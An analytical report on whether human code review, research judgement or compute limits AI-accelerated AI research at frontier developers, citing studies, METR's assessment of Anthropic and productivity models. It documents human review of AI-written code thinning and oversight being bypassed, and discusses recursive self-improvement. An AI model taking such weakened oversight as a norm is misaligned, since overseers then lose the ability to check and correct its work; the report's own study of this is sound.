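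Reviewers in open-source AI projects now comment much less per line of code. Bodkin and colleagues compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026 across 2,135 repositories (where projects store their code) belonging to 224 organisations. Most of the repositories came from AI developers, including makers of notable models and heavily funded start-ups. The rest were AI projects at larger organisations such as Google, Microsoft and Apache.

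The comment rate was the number of comments that people other than the author attached to particular lines, per thousand lines added or deleted. The calculation covered only merged changes that a person had reviewed, and ignored everything that happened more than eight weeks after a change was proposed. It also capped the comments from any one reviewer and the lines in any one change to limit the effect of extreme cases. In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate was 1.82 for changes with no detected AI use (46 percent of the earlier level) and 1.44 for changes with detected AI use (36 percent).

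Those rates may overstate the loss of attention. Over the same period, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, according to the monthly figures. Comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.10, a much smaller drop than in comments per line. Changes with detected AI use also received about 1.1 comments each, but averaged about 770 lines. Most of the fall in comments per line therefore came from changes growing larger without a matching increase in comments. Fewer comments per line could mean that reviewers were skimming, but also that the code had fewer faults or that AI reviewers had already pointed them out. Bodkin and colleagues thought the decline suggested reduced attention, and proposed comprehension audits to test directly whether the people responsible for the code understand it.

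The proportion of changes that received a human review held up better. It stayed near 80 percent for changes without detected AI use. It was usually lower for changes with detected AI use, with a median gap of 8 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted projects by their number of contributors. The comparison is also imprecise because some of the changes without detected AI use must have involved AI too. AI-written code often leaves no trace, and the researchers could detect AI use in only 17 percent of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026.

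Review was much lighter for the 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues called "fleet operators", each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The researchers associated these accounts with automation, but selected them by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI. People reviewed about half of the changes these accounts merged in early 2024, but only 20 percent in June 2026. Part of that fall came from projects joining the sample. Among repositories that were active throughout, the June rate was 44 percent. Reviewers left 0.8 comments per thousand lines on the changes they did review. Fleet operators produced 15.2 percent of all merged changes in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.7 percent in early 2024.

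Some open-source projects review even less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people produced with AI were closed without an explicit review, and that they closed faster than those from people alone or AI alone. This finding isn't directly comparable with the roughly 70 percent review rate for AI-assisted changes in the prominent AI projects, because it covers closed pull requests, which can include rejected ones, while the 70 percent figure covers only merged ones. The kind of project probably also accounts for some of the difference.

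Evidence from inside frontier developers is anecdotal. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote in 2026 that he barely looked at raw code any more. A pseudonymous colleague recalled that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two remarks can't show what happens across a company, but they are consistent with the other evidence.

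### Moving the checks elsewhere

A team can read less of the finished code without reducing human control if it moves the effort to other stages. Stolze and Strässle called this "layered supervision". People write down the design and conventions for an agent to follow before it starts. Automated tests and rules then reject code that breaks them, and people concentrate on the overall design and on whether they could diagnose the system if it failed.

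The architect who found review so slow estimated that two-thirds of the time now went into refining specifications. A front-end engineer at a digital agency said that any rule that mattered should be enforced automatically. Automated checks can detect duplicated code or forbidden links between parts of a system, so reviewers don't have to look for them. But participants reported that some assumptions were impossible to write down in advance. One manager could no longer change parts of his own system because he couldn't trace why they had been built that way. None of the participants accepted fully autonomous development.

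The five interviewees worked at different kinds of companies, and one researcher analysed the interviews. Stolze and Strässle also surveyed 50 computer science alumni of their Swiss university in late 2025, mostly senior engineers and technical leads. Only 13 used files of standing instructions to steer coding agents, and 23 wanted help with standards for reviewing AI-written code. The interviews show how some teams have adapted, but not how common the practice is or whether it catches as many faults as careful reading did.

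### Whether review holds output back or thins out

If the amount of code grows and reviewers keep their old standards, changes wait for review and output is limited by how fast reviewers can read. Output keeps growing if reviewers relax their standards or the company stops requiring human review for some changes, but each change then gets less attention.

The company that doubled its output is much better evidence for thinning. The queue model implies that if its reviewers had been near their limit in early 2025 and had kept reviewing as before, the backlog would have grown every month. Instead, each developer opened twice as many pull requests, the company merged most of them, and a third of all changes bypassed human reviewers. The longer review times suggest that review still caused some delay. Thinning can reduce a delay without removing it, so both effects may have been present.

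The GitHub study is consistent with people limiting output, but it doesn't specifically point to review as the cause. The decline in comments on open-source AI projects is consistent with less thorough review, although better code could explain some of it. Anthropic's own report of a bottleneck suggests that changes were waiting for review, yet the company was merging eight times as much code per engineer, which would have been very hard if reviewers had kept reading every line as they did in 2024.

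This weakens the forecast that review will become the bottleneck to AI development. The forecast assumes that a company will keep requiring people to read the code at roughly the present standard. Unlike a shortage of chips, a shortage of reviewers can be solved by changing a policy, at least for a while, and the software company did roughly that under pressure. Faults that reviewers would have caught may appear later, or the company may be left with code that nobody understands well enough to change.

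A developer could find out which effect it was experiencing by measuring a few things together.

| Measurement | If review holds output back | If review thins out |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first human review | Grows | Stays short |
| Number of changes waiting | Keeps growing | Stays stable |
| Reviewers' time per thousand lines | Stays steady | Falls |
| Share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers catch | Stays steady | Falls |

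No single measurement is enough, because a short wait could mean the company has plenty of reviewers, and less time per line could mean the code has become clearer. Planted faults are more informative because the company knows in advance what a careful reviewer should find. If reviewers spent less time per line but caught the same share of planted faults, the company would have some reason to think they were working more efficiently.

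The company would also need to know whether less human review was letting more serious faults into use. Bodkin and colleagues described a proposal by Chan and others for developers to record how severe each known defect was and how long it took to find, then compare this with the human and automated review the code had received. Such studies produce results late, since a fault can stay hidden for months. They would still be more informative than counting the changes a team later undid, because that count misses every fault that engineers fix in other ways.

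Ordinary code-review records already show how long changes wait for review and how many go unreviewed, so a frontier developer could publish both figures without new experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead published figures on how often people intervene while agents work. Bodkin and colleagues pointed out that these figures don't show whether the person who intervened understood the code or only saw that it had failed.

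## Who chooses the experiments and judges the results

A company that runs short of code reviewers can rely on automated tests, use AI reviewers or review code less strictly. It has fewer substitutes for the people who choose experiments and decide whether to believe the results, because it can rarely test whether those decisions were right.

### Why research decisions are harder to delegate than code

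Some engineering problems are open-ended but still easy to check. Anthropic described a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little other guidance. In about two hours, Claude found the one debugging setting responsible, a search that would normally have taken two to three days. Anyone could tell the answer was right because the fix stopped the crashes.

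Research often gives no such signal. If a new training method improves a small model by 1 percent, that number doesn't show whether the gain will last at full scale or whether another idea would have been a better use of the computing time. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan added in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology) that researchers need to know when to backtrack or try something unconventional.

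People disagree about research quality even when they can read the finished paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again.

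Wrong judgements are a serious problem when computing time is scarce. Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas, of which 50 would improve its next model, but can test only 20 at large scale. Its researchers first screen the ideas with small experiments, which 80 percent of the good ones pass. The company's gain then depends on how many bad ideas also pass.

| Screening | Ideas that pass | Share that would work | Expected successes in 20 large tests |
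|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Passes 20% of bad ideas | 230 | 17% | 3.5 |
| Passes 10% of bad ideas | 135 | 30% | 5.9 |

If agents doubled the number of ideas without changing their quality, the expected number of successes would stay the same, because the company could still test only 20 ideas. Halving the share of bad ideas that pass would raise the expected number of successes by 70 percent.

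### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

In an account of its own research published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To measure success, the company grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which makes the figures cleaner but probably also removes many of the tasks where research judgement matters most.

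Success rates generally rose from January to July, but OpenAI counted a task as successful even if a researcher had stepped in. The headline figures in its second report, on 18 November, were for tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | Unaided success in March | Unaided success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but in October agents failed or needed help on almost two-thirds of the longer tasks. A system can sometimes do a few days' work, as OpenAI's definition of an intern requires, and still be unreliable on tasks that take a single day. When agents succeed about half the time, a researcher who can't tell the good results from the bad has to check all of them.

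Success rates also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI reported 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the software that runs trained models and delivers their answers to users ("inference and serving"). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gave rates for broader categories between August and October: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. The Russian technology site iXBT gave rates for two more narrow categories in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), with 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

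Agents thus did better at analysis than at several kinds of programming, but this is weak evidence against the idea that judgement is harder to delegate, because a researcher who asks for an analysis has usually already decided what to analyse and why. The 58 percent figure therefore mostly measures whether agents can carry out a request. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's researchers still found agents weak at planning experiments and at research judgement, and work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of human effort to correct.

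OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring runs and writing inference code. At the rates above, agents would succeed 52 percent of the time. If the researchers then sent four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the success rate would rise to 68 percent without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was, since OpenAI found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on.

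In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam read OpenAI's figures as a sign that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. He looked at the length of tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time, a more useful standard than 50 percent for work that nobody will check closely. From June to October, that length grew much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmark results. Naam relied on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had not released equally detailed data.

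High-level planning, such as choosing research directions, made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's coding agents produced between January and August. The amount of text is a poor guide to who decides, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while the code to test an idea can take thousands of lines. Still, the finding is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

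Each OpenAI researcher now has far more agent work to judge. By October, agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest times. At the October average, a researcher who needed six minutes to judge each hour of agent work would spend more than four and a half hours a day on it. OpenAI has not published how long its researchers spend judging agent work.

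### Where the ideas behind recent models came from

For the November report, OpenAI also asked staff where the main ideas behind two models had come from: GPT-6 Astra (released in September) and GPT-6.2 Astra (released on the day of the report). The answers differed between the pre-training and post-training teams. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the model into a useful assistant.

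For GPT-6 Astra, pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, although models helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

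These are recollections, and people may remember their own contributions better than a suggestion from a tool. An idea that develops over a long conversation is also hard to credit to one side. The change between the two models involved a few researchers on one team over less than three months, which is too little to establish a trend, but it suggests that the division between human ideas and machine execution has started to become less clear in at least one part of OpenAI.

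Even when Codex suggested the crucial change, a researcher decided that it was worth trying. Some staff thought agents still lacked "research taste", the ability to recognise promising problems and approaches, and complained of "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone scaled it up. Infobae reported that one researcher still felt better than the models at picking ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

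The same researchers valued the agents highly as workers. In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The two opinions are compatible, because an assistant that tests ideas quickly is more useful to someone who knows which ideas to test.

### How Anthropic measures Claude's part in research

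In August 2026, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, according to the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises. This matches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation, so a person still approves the output. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously.

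The index therefore tracks who does the work much more closely than who makes the decisions. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so any error in Claude's estimate of how much of a task it handled becomes an error in the index.

In a separate test, Anthropic tried to measure judgement directly. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

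Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison was not like-for-like, because it had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In a repeat test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

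The second result was meant to check the judge, and it shows that the judge did not simply favour other versions of Claude. But the judge knew how the human's choice had turned out, while nobody had carried out the model's suggestion. This probably made the models look better when the researcher had gone wrong and worse when the researcher had chosen well. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. With so few moments, though, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

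The two results also show why a company can't yet hand all such decisions to the model. Suppose every decision resembled those in one of the two sets, and the model won 64 percent of the time in the first and 20 percent in the second. The model would match the researcher overall only if about 68 percent of the researcher's decisions were detours. A second opinion from the model might still help, but the researcher would have to recognise when to follow it.

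### Two questions without a score to raise

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could manage an entire research project without a fixed score to improve. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet published, so the agents could not find the answers online. The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model has learned from.

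Members of each paper's team wrote the question for the agent without hinting at a promising approach, and later graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and start other agents. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, plus $3,000 of model use, extra processors for experiments and internet access.

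The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the researchers' own early ideas. Even so, the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents misjudged what to do with early results. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, using data with artificial changes, and then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the reasoning "a huge leap".

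Both agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and the reviewers identified many of the faults that human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither looked for a different approach, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues noted that an AI system able to judge research reliably could help train better research agents. They couldn't tell whether their AI reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

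Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had six days for questions the researchers had spent months on, although the unused budgets suggest that time was not the main problem. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that some of the core team were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which could have influenced the design. To counter this, they recruited collaborators with other views and released the reviews and much of the run records.

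The team repeated the test on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, running in Codex. Sol improved on the first attempt by finding a real-world dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days, and most of the money was gone before it began testing a solution at scale. Its problems in Codex make it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures. However, newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since replaced those tested. The team also could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

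The test also removed people almost completely, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not do. A supervisor who saw the first agent drop two of its three methods after five hours could have sent it back with one sentence. The experiment is good evidence that people still added something important in mid-2026, but it can't show how much of their time the agents would have needed.

### Leaving people out where results are easy to measure

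For some research, waiting for a person mostly wastes time. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had spent months tuning the training of a model like GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. He then let an agent work on it overnight, and it found adjustments he had missed, including some that affected one another. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the process wherever an objective measure exists. He also thought researchers at major AI companies trusted their own intuition too much.

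An agent can run such a search alone because each trial produces a number, and the agent keeps the changes that improve it. If a trial takes five minutes, the agent can run 96 in eight hours. If a person takes ten minutes to look at each result and request the next trial, the agent can run only 32 in that time. The delay has no benefit if the person would have made the same choices as the agent.

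Anthropic regularly tests new models under these conditions by asking them to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautioned that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it does not translate into equally large gains in real training.

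The AI safety project in which Claude agents designed every experiment also had a clear score. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between the weaker model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic called the project open-ended, while Kirgis and colleagues grouped it with tasks that a computer can score automatically. The agents could choose their methods but not the measure of success, and that measure was no help when the result failed to carry over cleanly to larger models.

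Karpathy put a similar limit on his own advice. He said that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse," and he did not expect the rapid gains in coding and other easily checked work to carry over smoothly to areas that are harder to measure.

Human judgement limits AI development less when more of the work can be scored reliably. Anthropic argued that major new ideas arrive years apart, while most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, AI would keep speeding up development even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because people would spend most of their time setting direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5 percent and the rest took no time, development could go up to 20 times as fast under Amdahl's law. This assumes that people would choose equally well while each directing many more projects,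 which neither company has measured.

Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that agents could speed up work that has a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems more efficient, but did not think this would produce explosive progress in AI as a whole. They also conceded that the weakness they had found in open-ended research might not hold up overall progress. METR's measurements of Anthropic's progress show at least that development can accelerate while people still choose the experiments and judge the results.

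A frontier developer could narrow the disagreement by listing the changes that contributed most to its latest model and recording whether each had a reliable score before work on it began. If most did, removing people from that work would speed up a large part of development. If the biggest gains came from projects in which someone had to decide what to measure, more agents would mainly give that person more options to choose from. OpenAI's questions about who had the main ideas partly address this, but they cover where an idea came from, not how anyone knew it was good.

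## Whether people, compute or something else limits overall progress

A company can be short of reviewers, good judgement or processors and still be speeding up. Finding out which shortage limits overall progress requires comparing the company's progress with the resources it uses, and outsiders rarely see either. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine both its progress and its resources.

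### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. They interviewed Anthropic's staff and saw measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic also showed them its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its research.

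Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is that Anthropic's internal capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

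METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The staff it interviewed said AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. This fits McCandlish's summary that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

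METR stated that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead in algorithmic progress, compute for training, compute for experiments, or data. The statement does not cover human review. It also concerns only limits that would prevent further progress, so it does not rule out limits that would slow it.

Outsiders can't check the finding either, because METR disclosed that Anthropic had used its right to redact non-public information on most of the key evidence. The company said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. According to ETV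 Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster.

METR has rejected Anthropic's reasoning before, which is some reason to trust its judgement. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

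### Other explanations for the faster pace

A company's progress can accelerate without its researchers working any faster. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Performance made a one-off jump when these models arrived, and they then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can therefore make each hour of research more productive for a while, whoever does the research.

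Reasoning models only partly explain what METR saw. The first ones appeared in late 2024, so METR's comparison period already includes some of their effect.

A low starting rate could also exaggerate the change. Suppose Anthropic's index had risen by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier rate was unusually slow and 13 points would have been normal, the ratio to the normal rate would be only about 1.5. METR listed this among the reasons its estimate might be too high, along with the index's focus on tasks that are easy to verify. METR also gave reasons the estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

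The estimated speed-up depends partly on models that the public can't test. Mowshowitz noted that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and had otherwise continued at the old rate. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times and made the single-jump explanation harder to defend.

OpenAI's figures show a smaller acceleration. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reported that OpenAI's frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for the period since late 2024. That is about 17 percent faster. This does not show that Anthropic accelerated more, because the baselines differ. METR compared Anthropic with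 Anthropic's own past, while OpenAI compared itself with a trend that covers other companies and starts after reasoning models had arrived.

### Twelve times the productivity and twice the pace

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. According to The Indian Express, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If people really work 12 times as fast, it seems odd that the company improves its models only about twice as fast.

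Amdahl's law offers one way to reconcile the figures. If AI makes a share p of the original work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, an overall speed-up of 1.9 requires

1/1.9 = (1 − p) + p/12

which gives p = 0.52. About 52 percent of the original work would be in the accelerated part and 48 percent outside it. A project that used to take 100 days would now take about 53. The accelerated work would fill only 4 of those days, and the unchanged work would fill the other 48.

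The result is more sensitive to the overall speed-up than to the exact productivity figure, as long as the latter is large.

| Speed-up of the accelerated work | Overall speed-up | Share of original work accelerated | Share left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.9 times | 63% | 37% |
| 6 times | 1.9 times | 57% | 43% |
| 12 times | 1.5 times | 36% | 64% |
| 12 times | 1.9 times | 52% | 48% |
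| 12 times | 2.8 times | 70% | 30% |

These shares are only illustrative. The 12-times figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In its May review, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detail, and cited its own research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

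The two numbers also cover different periods. Staff were describing the latest internal model, while the 1.9 is an average over a year when most work used weaker models. People also change what they do when a tool improves. A researcher who now builds ten charts where one used to be enough may honestly report a tenfold gain, even though nine of them add little to the next model. Finally, applying Amdahl's law here assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up, but METR attributed most, not all, of it to AI.

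Even if the unchanged share were exactly 48 percent, it could include waiting for processors, training runs that take a fixed time, meetings and decisions as well as human review. Suppose that, in a project that originally took 100 days, review accounted for 8 of the 48 unchanged days and experiments for 40. Eliminating review would cut the accelerated project from 53 days to 45 and raise the overall speed-up to 2.2 times. If review instead accounted for 40 days and experiments for 8, eliminating review would cut the project to 13 days, a speed-up of almost 8 times. The published figures don't show how the unchanged time is divided between review and other work.

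The numbers can also be reconciled if no part of the work stays fixed. Cotra published *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) the day after METR's assessment. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra treated a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are better algorithms and designs that get more out of each processor. Since training compute is still growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to provide all the extra growth. If algorithms and compute had contributed equally to growth, doubling the overall growth rate would require algorithms to improve three times as fast. If compute had contributed half as much as algorithms, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3 times, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of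 the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Labour is only one input to better algorithms, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, in the form

research effort = √(labour × experiment compute)

Without more compute, a company needs four times the labour to double its research effort and nine times to triple it. Cotra then adjusted for improvements getting harder as the easiest ideas run out, and estimated a labour uplift of perhaps 10 times. She called this estimate very uncertain but surprisingly close to the 12 times that staff reported.

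A tenfold uplift in this sense is more than the gain from making a team ten times as large. Ten people have to divide the work and coordinate, so they rarely achieve ten times as much as one. Cotra compared the uplift to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. To that researcher, the wait for an experiment to finish or a colleague to reply would also feel much longer.

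The two explanations fit the same evidence but lead to very different forecasts. The Amdahl column of the table holds the 48 percent fixed. The other column applies Cotra's formula before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Labour uplift | Overall speed-up if 48% of the work stays fixed | Overall speed-up under Cotra's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 1.9 | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| 24 times | 2.0 | 2.9 to 3.6 |
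| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.5 to 7 |

If staff soon reported that their productivity had doubled again while Anthropic's index kept rising at the same rate, that would be evidence for a fixed remainder, but not proof, because harder problems could have the same effect. A sharp further rise in the index, with compute growing as before, would be evidence against one.

### The case for compute

Apart from people, compute is the strongest candidate for what limits overall progress. An AI agent can write the code for a researcher's idea in minutes, but testing the idea takes processors. Even if AI ran the whole research process without human delays, the supply of processors would still limit how many ideas it could test.

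Agents also use processors, so more AI labour can mean fewer experiments. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. The top 10% used around $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than its prices, but the rapid increase shows that the company can't treat AI labour as free.

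In a survey published on 18 November, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its compute. The smaller figure for compute suggests that staff value an extra 1 percent of compute more than an extra 1 percent of people.

Suppose a team's output depends on headcount and compute as in Cotra's formula, but with unequal weights. If staff regard losing 40 percent of headcount as being as bad as losing 30 percent of compute, compute has a weight of 0.59 and headcount 0.41. Ten percent more compute would then raise output by about 5.8 percent, and ten percent more people would raise it by about 4 percent. On these rough numbers, both inputs matter and neither sets a hard limit on output by itself.

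The same answers imply a much smaller productivity gain than Anthropic's staff reported. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 people without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, not 12. The team as a whole would produce about 1.2 times as much.

Some of the gap may come from differences between the companies' models, but the surveys also asked different questions. Staff asked about losing colleagues may have considered more than output, which would make the agents look less valuable than they are. A team might also lose 40 percent of its people by dropping its least important projects, in which case even 1.7 would be too high. Neither survey measured what people produced. Still, staff would find it harder to exaggerate the agents' value when asked what they would give up, and the gap between the surveys is a good reason not to base a forecast on the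 12-times figure.

METR's finding counts against the strongest version of the compute argument, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued a week after the assessment that this rules out the strong compute bottlenecks some economists had proposed. Under the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, if labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, 12 times the labour multiplies research effort by only 1.85, and no amount of labour can more than double it. Cotra estimated that the faster pace required 2.5 to 3 times the research effort, which is above that limit.

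This argument holds only if AI labour caused most of the speed-up, and Anthropic redacted the main evidence for that. Agents may also have helped the company get more out of its existing processors. An agent that halves the compute an experiment needs lets the company run twice as many, so progress can accelerate even if labour is a poor substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments, could therefore still be correct.

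Davidson also thought compute could become a bottleneck later, and had always found this more plausible than an earlier bottleneck. Agents may first remove inefficiencies that are easy to fix, then reach a stage where every remaining idea needs a large test. A doubling so far does not show that a further doubling is possible with the same processors.

Some improvements may not appear until a company trains larger models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, published on 26 November, Davidson gave an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers limited to small runs might discard it. If much algorithmic progress is like this, a company can't keep up the pace by doing more research without adding processors.

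Davidson expected the drag to be small because he guessed that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. Over several years, training runs grow enormously, so a measurement would mix gains from new ideas with gains that appeared only because the runs were larger. Over a few months, the runs grow much less, so most of the measured progress should come from new ideas. He called on companies to publish the data needed to check.

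OpenAI warned in September that AI research has many potential bottlenecks. It had reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it said overall progress would probably not keep up with those measures. It did not name the bottlenecks or say whether people or compute was the greater limit.

### Whether faster research will keep getting faster

If AI is already speeding up AI research, each improved model should help produce the next one sooner. But progress may not keep accelerating, because the next improvement may also be harder to find.

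Suppose each 10-point gain on a capability index makes research 30 percent faster, but each step takes 20 percent more work than the one before. Each step then takes about 92 percent as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If each step takes 40 percent more work instead, it takes about 8 percent longer than the last, so progress slows even though researchers keep getting faster.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September, about two months before METR's assessment, that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's evidence suggests the loops are stronger than many people had assumed, but it does not settle whether they can sustain themselves, because a company can double its pace once and then continue at the new pace or slow down.

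Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But her own account of research includes a strong force in the other direction, since faster progress uses up the easiest ideas sooner, and the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. The extrapolation therefore holds only if the models' usefulness to researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, which one year of data can't establish.

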